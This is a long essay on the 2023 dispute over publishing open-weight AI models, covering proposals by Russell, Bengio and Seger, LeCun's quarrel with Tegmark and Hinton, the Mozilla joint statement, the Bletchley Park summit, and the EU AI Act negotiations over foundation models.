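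Russell used a better analogy at the hearing. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb from it, the company would bear some of the liability, even if the label advised against keeping too much in one place. Uranium has peaceful uses, and governments control it more strictly the more enriched it is. A capability threshold would treat models in roughly the same way. But Russell was arguing for liability, which would let a company publish a model and make the company pay for foreseeable harm.

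Russell's main proposals covered both open and closed systems. In his written evidence, he asked for basic safety requirements and for the removal from the market of any system that violated them (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Such a rule would burden open models more, because a company can stop distributing an open model but cannot retrieve the copies. Russell also suggested designing computers that refuse to run any program unless they can verify that it is safe. This might apply even to copies that people had already downloaded, but it would mean rebuilding much of the world's computing and would give great power to whoever decides what counts as safe.

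Bengio's position is less clear, because he went further in speech than in writing. When Senator Blumenthal asked for remedies for election disinformation, Bengio said that one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". Taken literally, that would have stopped the release of the next Llama regardless of its test results. His other proposals all involved some form of threshold. Later in the same hearing, he said that dangerous code was a tiny minority of all open-source code, and that government should define a dangerous system, keep revising the definition, and have new models evaluated against it before release. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he proposed restricting access to advanced models to licence holders only "beyond a critical threshold of competency". By December he was asking that a regulator, not a company's chief executive,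 decide whether a powerful model could be open-sourced.

He also signed a statement with Russell, Seger and scientists from China and the West after a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records that they asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives". They did not ask for a ban on open release, but they wanted developers to show that their most advanced systems would not cross red lines, and governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that did. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that people have downloaded, so this demand would be hard to reconcile with publishing any model that might come near a red line.

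Seger and colleagues put the most emphasis on testing and staged release. They propose that a developer offer successively larger versions of a model through its own service, and watch how people use and misuse each one before offering the next. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards, that is a strong sign that people would misuse the open version, where anyone could remove them. If few problems appear, the developer can publish the weights with more confidence. Staged release makes people wait longer for the model, and competitors may take the market first. Seger and colleagues say they do not claim that any existing model is already too risky, and they decline to predict how risky the next generation will be. But they also call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and a cautious regulator would act on that assumption much as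 it would on a prediction.

None of these critics proposed to end open-source AI in general. LeCun's description fits Hinton's remark about big models and Bengio's spoken answer to Blumenthal, but not the written proposals from Bengio, Russell and Seger.

LeCun still had some reason to worry about the written proposals. In December 2023 Bengio wanted regulators to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, as they do with a new drug. In July he had told the senators that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. If he was right, no company could supply the proof, and a threshold would work as a ban on every model above it. The effect would then depend heavily on where the threshold was set. Seger and colleagues listed abilities that would justify withholding a model, such as giving material help with biological or chemical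 weapons, attacking critical infrastructure or manipulating people very effectively. Bengio suggested using the amount of training computation as a rough measure of danger. This is more than LeCun offered, but Meta could not have used either proposal in 2023 to determine whether it could publish its next model.

### Other ways to get the benefits of openness

Anyone who wants to keep weights private has to explain how outsiders will check the models and how people beyond a few companies will benefit from them. To allow outside checks, Seger and colleagues propose that developers give vetted researchers and auditors more access than ordinary customers get. Some would use a special interface that allows flexible fine-tuning, and a few would receive the weights under conditions. Developers could also pay members of the public who report failures. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more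 than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, although it said few revealed problems its own testers had missed.

Under these arrangements, the developer decides who gets access. Seger and colleagues admit that a company may pick friendly auditors or steer outside research through the permissions it grants, and they suggest that an independent body decide instead. Russell told the senators that he had spent three years negotiating with a large social media platform over research data, only for the company to back out at the end. An OECD official then told him that he was about the tenth person to report the same experience. A researcher who has downloaded a model needs nobody's consent, an advantage that no voluntary scheme can match. Seger and colleagues also concede that people who study the inner workings of models need almost complete access to them, though they thought in 2023 that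 the available methods were too immature to use on the largest models.

They distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people develop it, letting more people use it, spreading the profits, and giving the public a say in how it is governed. They think open release does most for development and least for governance. When Meta publishes a model, many programmers can change it, but the public has no say in the decision to publish. To give the public a say, they propose regulation and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, and they note that Meta had run public deliberations on difficult questions. They also suggest a special share in an AI company, held in trust for the public, that could outvote all the others.

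This is a fair criticism of the claim that open weights make AI democratic. But a citizens' assembly in California would do little for the Indian team that wanted a model in 22 languages, or for a government that feared an American company might cut off its access. Staged release would serve them better, because developers would publish the weights if the tests allowed it.

### What the critics concede about power

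The critics accept that keeping models closed can concentrate power. Seger and colleagues warn that companies may use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. Bengio proposed licensing on the condition that a substantial share of licence holders be bound to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the public good, so that a few corporations did not capture them all.

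In December 2023 Bengio wrote that a single closed system far ahead of all others would increase the danger of excessive power. An authoritarian government might seize it, criminals might obtain it through a leak, or its makers might lose control of it, and nobody else would have the means to resist. He proposed several non-profit laboratories, funded by governments in different democracies, which would share information so that the others could respond if one system went wrong. This is somewhat like LeCun's hope that good AI would defeat bad AI, but Bengio would entrust the defence to a few supervised institutions, while LeCun would give the models to everyone. Bengio's plan depends on governments staying trustworthy. He told the senators that even a democratic government might not, which was why he wanted several countries involved.

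Bengio briefed the UN Security Council in September 2025, nine months after LeCun had addressed it. He described three risks. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the first was "market and power concentration", because very capable AI could shift power to a few companies, countries or individuals. The others were malicious use, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the loss of human control. LeCun had long treated the concentration of power as his main concern, but Bengio did not mention open weights and asked for different remedies: international red lines, technical means of verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other, and worldwide sharing of benefits such as advances in medicine.

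Yoshua Bengio was still addressing the risks of open-weight models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published on 30 September 2025 and listed among his publications on FAR AI's page about him. He and his co-authors credited open-weight models with advantages that closed ones lack, and set out 16 technical challenges in managing their risks, from training data to monitoring after release.

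## The October 2023 joint statement and the Bletchley Park summit

Britain called the Bletchley Park summit to discuss the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models. In the days before it opened on 1 November 2023, the dispute over open models became a personal quarrel on X. On 29 October Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose Future of Life Institute had organised the March letter calling for a pause, asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". In the same post, collected by DailyAI, Tegmark thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk.

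LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open research and development in AI. He wrote that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he and Tegmark would both call a catastrophe. The Decoder described the post as directed at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but LeCun was answering Tegmark.

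### The accusation and the replies

LeCun accused the executives of lobbying for strict rules to hurt their competitors. He did not attribute that motive to Hinton and Bengio, and told Hinton on 31 October that they were helping the lobbyists "inadvertently". The charge against the executives fails if they believed what they were saying, and LeCun soon allowed that some of them did. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes him as saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", though wrong. In another post, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, he wrote that he knew Hassabis, at least, to be sincere. The lobbying alone could not prove LeCun's charge, because a sincere executive would ask for strict rules whether or not they hurt his competitors.

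Hassabis answered on the Tuesday. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC, whose report NBC Chicago carried as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied that DeepMind wanted regulatory capture and listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling much more capable systems. He said misuse raised a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", which was the closest he came to discussing open models. The same report said DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach to AI before the summit, so LeCun had reason to ask how much influence the company had, although a government can take advice from a company without writing rules in its favour. Critics still feared capture in July 2026,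 when all three executives were calling for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

According to LeCun, Tegmark asked again why AI would not kill everyone and said this question was separate from open source. Tegmark was right that the two questions are logically separate, because a rule can both protect large companies and prevent a disaster, and a legislator would then have to compare the two effects. LeCun did not need to make this comparison because he thought the disaster was imaginary.

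Hinton's best-known reply was to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, rather than to LeCun. Ng had told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about that threat. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) sets this beside LeCun's post about inadvertent help. Hinton's answer does not address LeCun's complaint, which was about how companies might use Hinton's warnings.

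Hinton also mocked LeCun's expectation that good AI would defeat bad AI. He proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons, since "the good guys (us) will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". On the summit's first day, LeCun repeated in more measured terms that governments should regulate products, not research, and objected in particular to "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

### What the signatories asked for

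Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* between LeCun's first post and the opening of the summit. The statement is about a page long and begins by conceding that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them.

The signatories then argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous". The first claim is correct, since people do abuse closed models. But the signatories compare open and closed models only on whether abuse happens. They don't address whether anyone can stop it afterward, which was the critics' main concern.

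In their sharpest sentence, the signatories call the idea that tight, proprietary control of the underlying models is "the only path" to protection from society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Few of the critics held this view. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to withhold some models and publish others after a staged release, and Bengio wanted several publicly funded laboratories. Any of them could have agreed with the signatories on this point and still asked for limits on the most capable models.

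The signatories also warn that "quickly rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. They do not say which kind is wrong. No bill, licensing scheme or computing threshold appears in the text, and neither does the word "weights". What they request is investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", with three aims:

- to speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it causes, through independent research and shared knowledge;
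- to increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems;
- to make it easier for new companies to enter the field and build AI responsibly.

Open weights would serve these aims unevenly. They would help independent researchers a great deal and new companies most of all, but they may hinder monitoring, because no regulator has a list of who runs downloaded copies.

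The signatories then admit that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", the question LeCun was campaigning on.

| Question | LeCun in autumn 2023 | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| May the law restrict the release of models? | It should not make open release illegal or difficult | Warns against "the wrong kind of regulation" without describing it |
| May it regulate research and development? | No | Takes no position |
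| May it regulate AI products? | Yes | Takes no position |
| Is human extinction a serious risk? | No | Does not discuss extinction |
| Why do some companies want regulation? | They are attempting regulatory capture | Does not discuss their motives |

When LeCun announced that he had signed the letter, he told his followers that it "makes the case for open AI platforms and systems". This is a fair reading of its last line, in which openness is "an antidote, not a poison". But the letter is too general for a government official to use it to decide whether to let Meta publish its next model.

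Signatories who had specific demands made them outside the joint statement. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng urged governments not to outlaw open source software or pass regulations that stifle it. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, argued in a submission to the US Senate on 8 November that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into AI's gatekeepers. A sentence to that effect in the joint statement would have given the governments at Bletchley something to accept or refuse, but fewer people would probably have signed it.

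### Authorship, date and the growth of the list

The statement does not name a drafter. Mozilla's *Charging ahead on AI openness and safety* (2024) describes it as a letter that Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated. The first two signatories are Camille François of Columbia and Surman of Mozilla, so they or their colleagues probably wrote it. LeCun is the seventeenth. He called it an open letter "from the Mozilla Foundation, which I signed", and nothing suggests that he helped draft it.

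The published text has no date either, but two of Mozilla's later posts narrow it to two days. One places the letter in October 2023, before the summit. The other, *A Third Way on AI* (2023), is dated Tuesday 7 November and says that its authors had signed the letter "last week". The letter therefore came out on Monday 30 or Tuesday 31 October. Tuesday is more likely, because the collection of LeCun's posts, which seems to run from newest to oldest, lists his announcement after a message he sent on the 31st.

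The joint statement had about 150 signatories on 2 November, the summit's second day, according to Wodecki (2023) in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*. Five days later Mozilla counted more than 1,500, and the total eventually reached 1,821. If Wodecki's figure is right, ministers at Bletchley could have seen about a twelfth of the final list.

### The people who signed

Several of the most prominent signatories worked for companies that restrictions on open models would have hurt. Joelle Pineau, who helped lead Meta's AI research, signed alongside LeCun. Chief executive Arthur Mensch, Charles Gorintin and Cédric O signed from Mistral, a Paris start-up that had published the weights of its first model in September. Two more signatories came from Hugging Face, whose site distributes open models. They may all have believed the statement, but given their companies' interests, their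 support is weak evidence that open release is safe.

The signatures of researchers who study harms that AI already causes are more informative, because many of these researchers were critics of the large technology companies, including Meta. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla fellow, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute all signed. So did Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who had long attacked Facebook for its part in spreading disinformation. People who investigate discrimination or fraud had their own reason to favour openness, because they need access to the systems they study and companies often refuse it.

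Some in this group also thought that talk of extinction distracted from the people AI was already harming. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, took this view that October. His essay *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) calls the hype about hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". People who hold this view agree with LeCun about extinction but can still want much stricter rules for Meta.

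The open-source organisations included the Linux Foundation, Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation (through Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia) and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full. Stefano Maffulli signed for the Open Source Initiative, which had objected a few months earlier that Llama 2's licence was not open source. He and LeCun could sign the same text because it does not settle what "open" means for AI. The signatories mention the debate over the term and say that it "should not slow us down".

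France was strongly represented. Jean-Noël Barrot, then its digital minister, signed, as did Bruno Sportisse of the national computing institute INRIA and Anne Bouverot of the École Normale Supérieure. Cédric O, whom Marcus introduces as a former French minister in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, had also recently been in government. Bouverot, LeCun, Mensch and O sat on a committee that advised the French government on AI. Barrot's signature probably mattered more than most, since France was then negotiating the EU's AI Act. Mozilla lists the first 82 names with their affiliations, and the only other serving minister among them was Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

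Even Bengio's own institute was divided. Irina Rish and Blake Richards, both researchers at Mila in Montreal, signed.

A list this varied is good evidence for the modest claim that all the signatories endorsed, that outsiders need to be able to examine AI systems, but it does not show that all 1,821 agreed with LeCun about the law. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) recalls the letter and then describes opinion in the field as ranging from support for staged release, which Seger and colleagues had proposed, to a desire for every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. Press coverage tended to overlook these differences. Wodecki called the signatories "open-source believers" and attributed to them LeCun's and Ng's view that the summit's concern with extinction was misguided, although the letter does not mention extinction.

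### Open models at the summit

LeCun attended the summit, and DW named him among those present. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who was there on the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Meta promoted an optimistic view of AI "in force", through LeCun on the science and Nick Clegg on policy. Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that before the summit he warned against premature calls for regulation and likened the fears to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle.

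On the first day, the participants met in eight roundtables. The UK government published summaries of the discussions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), acting as chair of the summit, and stated that they were not government policy. The summaries do not attribute opinions to individuals, so readers cannot tell from them what LeCun said or whether he persuaded anyone.

The fullest passage on open models comes from the roundtable on unpredictable advances, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The group said "open access models" had "some benefits like transparency and enabling research", but that nobody could withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities after its release. It said this deserved "particular concern" because of the potential for misuse, though it also wanted an open discussion to balance risks and benefits. The group's position is closer to that of Seger and colleagues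 than to LeCun's, and the passage contains no recommendation.

Two other roundtables touched on the subject. Participants in the one on international action, led by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, expected many more countries to host frontier systems, including open-source models "which can quickly spread". The scientists in the other, led by Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought people should discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and that the size of a model mattered. A fourth roundtable, on national policy, had licensing and open-source models on its agenda, but its summary mentions neither.

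LeCun's other premises received mixed support. The roundtable on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less skilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. LeCun conceded almost as much about bioweapons. In one of the posts collected on Hugging Face, he wrote that a language model might help someone find instructions a bit faster than a search engine would, but he asked whether that person could do the hard laboratory work. The roundtable on loss of control agreed with him that existing models posed no existential risk and were bad at planning. But it found too little evidence to rule out the danger from later models, and it suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development, which he firmly opposed. McLean's group came closest to his position. It wanted new kinds of AI designed to be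 safe, and it warned against the concentration of power that had occurred on the internet. It also wanted off switches that nobody could remove, which a developer could hardly guarantee on a downloaded model.

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, was much more favourable to open release than Zeng's summary. He told Politico that he wanted AI to spread to the developing world, so there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". Wodecki, who repeats the remark, called him a high-profile backer of LeCun's side, though the remark did not commit Britain to any policy. Dowden chaired a roundtable on the second day about international priorities for the next five years, but the UK government's summaries of that day, published on 3 November, do not mention open models under his roundtable or any other.

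The summit's two main agreements left the issue of open models unresolved. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Wodecki's summary, they promised to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to seek more transparency from developers, while each country kept the right to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Governments could sign this whether they welcomed or feared open weights. Meyer (2023) gave his verdict in his title, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*.

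The agreement on safety testing came closer to affecting Meta. On 2 November ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including Meta and Mistral. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they accepted that developers and governments should assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment. They did not distinguish between open and closed models, although only testing before release can keep an open model's dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

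The participants did not say what test result should stop a release, so Meta and Mistral could take part without giving up the right to publish. LeCun did not object to testing, and he welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which was to examine the next generation of models. He hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations". He presumably expected the data to support his view. The agreement did not oblige companies to act on the data if they contradicted it.

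### What can be traced to the statement

The published records from Bletchley contain no decision or sentence attributed to the joint statement. Open models were among the topics for two of the first day's roundtables, but the organisers had very probably chosen those topics before the statement came out. Dowden's sympathy for open models is consistent with the statement but does not show that it influenced him. His reason was access for the developing world, which the signatories do not mention, and Wodecki quotes him without suggesting that he had read the statement.

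On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order that told the Department of Commerce to collect views on the risks and benefits of foundation models with widely available weights. Mozilla praised this a week later as the kind of balanced process it wanted, but the order was not a response to the letter, since officials must have drafted it well before anyone could sign. Nor did the letter prompt the EU's debate, as Mozilla itself noted that lawmakers there were already considering how to treat open source. Barrot's signature publicly linked a negotiating government to the cause, which may have encouraged others, though he probably signed because France already leaned towards supporting open models.

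The letter produced a lasting network. Mozilla and Columbia went on to hold a series of meetings, which they trace back to the letter. The first, on 29 February 2024, brought together more than 40 people, including LeCun, Surman, François, Raji, Kak and Maffulli. The signatories had postponed defining openness, and this meeting led to a paper that sets out what it can mean for each component of an AI system, from data to user interfaces. A second meeting, in San Francisco that November, was an official event in the run-up to the Paris summit. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published its proceedings in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*.

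The February participants also said more than the letter did about how to judge danger. They called comparing the marginal risk of open systems with that of closed ones "one promising approach". The result of that test depends on the model, and a capable enough open model could fail it.

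## How the EU AI Act came to treat open models differently

The governments at Bletchley could leave open models out of their declaration, but the EU's negotiators had to decide whether the AI Act would apply to these models. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament then each adopted its own version. Negotiators for the three institutions settled the differences in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023. The duties of a company that published a model's weights changed several times during this process.

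| Date | Text | Duties of a company that publishes a general model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None, unless the model is part of a high-risk system |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | None; whoever puts the model to a high-risk use takes on the duties |
| 13 May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Many of the high-risk duties, if the model could serve a high-risk use |
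| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Similar to the French draft, with open source expressly included |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | A separate set of duties for all foundation models, open or closed |
| 6 December 2023 | Trilogue draft | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data; many more duties if the model poses systemic risk |

### The Council brings general-purpose AI into the law

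The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and set strict duties for those it classed as high-risk, such as running an electricity supply or deciding who gets a place at a school. Models were outside the law unless someone built them into a high-risk system, as EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* explains. LeCun later asked for almost exactly this rule, under which a company could have published any weights it liked, and the duties would have fallen on, say, the firm that used them to run a power grid.

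Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU's meetings in the second half of 2021, made the rule explicit in the *Presidency compromise text* (2021). The text added an Article 52a, under which merely putting a "general purpose AI system" on the market would not bring it under the Act. Anyone who then marketed or used the system for a regulated purpose would count as its provider and take on the duties. The article applied to both open-source and other software. The same draft excluded systems used only for research and development, a version of the demand about research that LeCun pressed at Bletchley two years later. It did not settle whether publishing a model for anyone to download is research.

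France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian rule. The draft it circulated on 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), covered general-purpose systems however their makers supplied them, "including as open source software". It also covered pre-trained models that users would still have to fine-tune. If such a system could have a high-risk use, its provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Providers would check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

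Meta could not have used the draft's exemption for small and medium-sized companies, but it could have tried another exception. This one exempted providers whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Llama 2's licence later contained something similar, although it banned only certain fields. A provider that relied on the exception and then learned of significant misuse had to take "all necessary measures" to prevent more of it. OpenAI could have cut off the customers responsible, but a company that had published its weights could have done very little. The exception would therefore have been far more useful to the makers of closed models, even though the French draft's wording treated open and closed models alike.

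The Council of the EU adopted its common position in December 2022, and its press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), called the position "a delicate balance". According to EleutherAI, the position kept the wording on pre-trained models and open-source software and applied many of the high-risk requirements to them.

### Parliament's exemption and its exception

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted that position, and Parliament wrote its own while Microsoft and Google were releasing rival chatbots. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft dated 14 April, defined a "foundational model" as a system that is trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks. Two committees adopted a report with 771 amendments on 11 May, and the full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

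Parliament was the first of the three institutions to treat open source as a separate category. It exempted AI components under free and open-source licences unless a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk, banned or specially regulated system. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an official summary, presents this exemption as support for innovation. It omits the sentence in Parliament's text that mattered most to Meta, which denied the exemption to foundation models. A company that published a model like Llama 2 would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI.

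A new Article 28b set out these duties. The provider had to identify and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, govern its training data, measure the model's use of energy and other resources, run a quality management system, and keep documentation for ten years. It also had to enter the model in an EU register, according to *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Makers of generative models had to disclose that their output came from AI, guard against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

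It was unclear whether Article 28b even applied to someone who simply uploaded weights to a public site. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), by Open Future, a European think tank that supports open source, pointed out that the article covered models under open-source licences, while Recital 12b said that publishing components on open repositories should not count as putting them on the market. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of a law and cannot override an article. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* criticised the same mismatch and asked Parliament to move the protection into the binding text.

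EleutherAI knew from experience why volunteers would struggle with Article 28b. It had been an informal group of researchers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so nobody could have promised to keep its documents for ten years. Such groups usually train models on borrowed computers, and only the owner can measure the electricity they use. A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law. These are good objections on behalf of small developers, but none of these requirements would have prevented Meta from publishing Llama 2, since it had lawyers, its own data centres and money for auditors.

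### Three appeals to the negotiators

Developers explicitly argued for open source before LeCun joined the public campaign against Parliament's text. That spring, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large datasets for training AI, defended openness on grounds of safety, competition and the protection of private data in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) discussed the letter on 2 May. LAION asked for rules that open-source researchers could reasonably meet, including exemptions "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed services; duties in proportion to a model's risk; and public supercomputers for European researchers.

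LAION warned against treating all foundation models as high-risk. By Sidley's account, the version that Parliament adopted in June did not do so by default, although it still imposed heavy separate duties on them. LAION's position was less absolute than LeCun's. It wanted the highest-risk systems tested in a secure, supervised environment, and it used "open source" to mean releasing the data and training code as well as the weights. An exemption on those terms would not have covered Llama 2, because Meta did not release its training data. The list of supporters does not include LeCun, but it does include Irina Rish of Mila, who later signed the Mozilla statement with him.

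The letter that LeCun did sign, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 30 June 2023. It has more than 150 signatories, most of them executives, including the heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour, Danone and Deutsche Telekom. Mistral's three founders also signed it. According to a Reuters report (Mukherjee, 2023), Cédric O, France's former digital minister, organised the letter with the venture capitalist Jeannette zu Fürstenberg and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus.

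The signatories' main complaint was that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that high costs and liability would drive companies and investors out of Europe, leaving it less productive than America. Like LeCun, they expected AI assistants to replace search engines and give their makers power over culture. Unlike him, they did not conclude that the models must be open, and the letter does not mention open source or weights. It would have helped a European company with a closed model as much as Mistral, which had not yet published anything.

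More surprisingly, the signatories accepted duties on the developers of models. They listed a "duty of care in model development", labels on AI-generated content and "safety testing prior to the introduction of new models" as requirements that "must be enforced". LeCun thus signed a demand that Seger or Bengio could have shared, less than four months before he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was counterproductive. A duty of care in development is hard to describe as a rule on applications, though he may not have agreed with every sentence of the letter and may have cared mainly about its attack on Parliament's text.

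Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, told Reuters that the signatories' suggestions were already in the draft and that he was convinced they had not read it carefully. He was partly right, since the draft included disclosure and outside experts. But the executives also objected to Parliament writing the duties into the law. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert regulator to work out the details with industry. O told Reuters that Parliament had moved from regulating risks to regulating a technology, "which was not in the initial text". That was true of the Commission's proposal, but France had circulated its own rules for general-purpose systems in May 2022, the year O left office.

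On 26 July, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future published a position paper, which EleutherAI hosts on its site. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) says that Parliament's rules on foundation models prompted the paper. The six organisations asked the negotiators to define "AI component", to confirm in the law that sharing components on public repositories creates no duties, to keep Parliament's proposed AI Office, and to let researchers test systems with real users. They also asked for two levels of duties on foundation models. All models on the market, open or closed, would need a risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed some threshold.

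The executives wanted lighter rules for everyone, while the six organisations wanted rules that took account of how developers release and use a model. Two people, Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for AI and Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association, supported both LAION's letter and the executives'. The July paper is much more useful to a legislator than either letter, because it specifies the paragraphs to change and the duties the six organisations would accept.

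### LeCun's seat on the French committee

LeCun gained a formal role in French policy on 19 September 2023, the day he testified to the US Senate. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on generative AI and gave it six months to propose changes to the national strategy. The government's press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023), lists 15 members under two chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who later worked on the Paris summit. The members included LeCun, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, and O. The release describes O as a consultant and former minister but does not mention his connection with Mistral.

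Seven of the 15 members had signed the executives' letter in June: Bouverot, LeCun, Mensch, O, Gilles Babinet of the national digital council, Bernard Charlès of the software company Dassault Systèmes, and Luc Julia, Renault's chief scientist. The government wanted to hear arguments against Parliament's rules, and it had appointed several people who could make them. The committee was not simply a lobby for open models, however, as its other members included a scientist from Google, a trade unionist, a law professor connected with the culture ministry, and academic researchers.

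Borne's government asked the committee, among other things, to define regulation suited to different sectors. That fits LeCun's preference for rules on applications, although ministers chose the wording before the committee began work. The press release does not mention the AI Act, and the committee's six months ran until March 2024, three months after negotiators in Brussels reached their deal. If LeCun influenced the French position through the committee, he did so in conversation or interim advice.

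### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on foundation models. According to *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), they proposed that providers regulate themselves and that the Act apply only to high-risk applications. The Act would then have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. The proposal would have exempted open and closed models alike, so, like the June letter, it was not about openness.

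Meyer thought the governments were probably protecting local companies. Germany supported Aleph Alpha, an AI company backed by SAP and Bosch, and France had Mistral. O, whom Meyer calls a co-founder of Mistral and a close ally of President Macron, led its lobbying. He argued on LinkedIn that Parliament's rules could be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty", according to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*. Tegmark told O on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios. This is a reasonable rule about conflicts of interest, but it does not address O's prediction that European companies would lose access to the best models.

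The Innovator placed LeCun with Cédric O among the opponents of regulating foundation models, and Bengio and Hinton among the supporters. In a jointly signed article in Le Monde, Bengio, Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of the think tank The Future Society, and others argued that binding rules would help European providers because compliance would work as a "trust label" with customers. That seems optimistic for a small company competing with OpenAI, since OpenAI could earn the same label more easily.

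Bengio and Hinton also signed open letters with Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur known for criticizing the large AI companies. They gave two main reasons for putting duties on the maker of the model. First, only the maker knows the model's training data, guardrails and likely weaknesses, so a hospital or small firm that builds on it cannot deal with its risks. Second, self-regulation fails if a single company does not comply, because one unsafe model can endanger the public.

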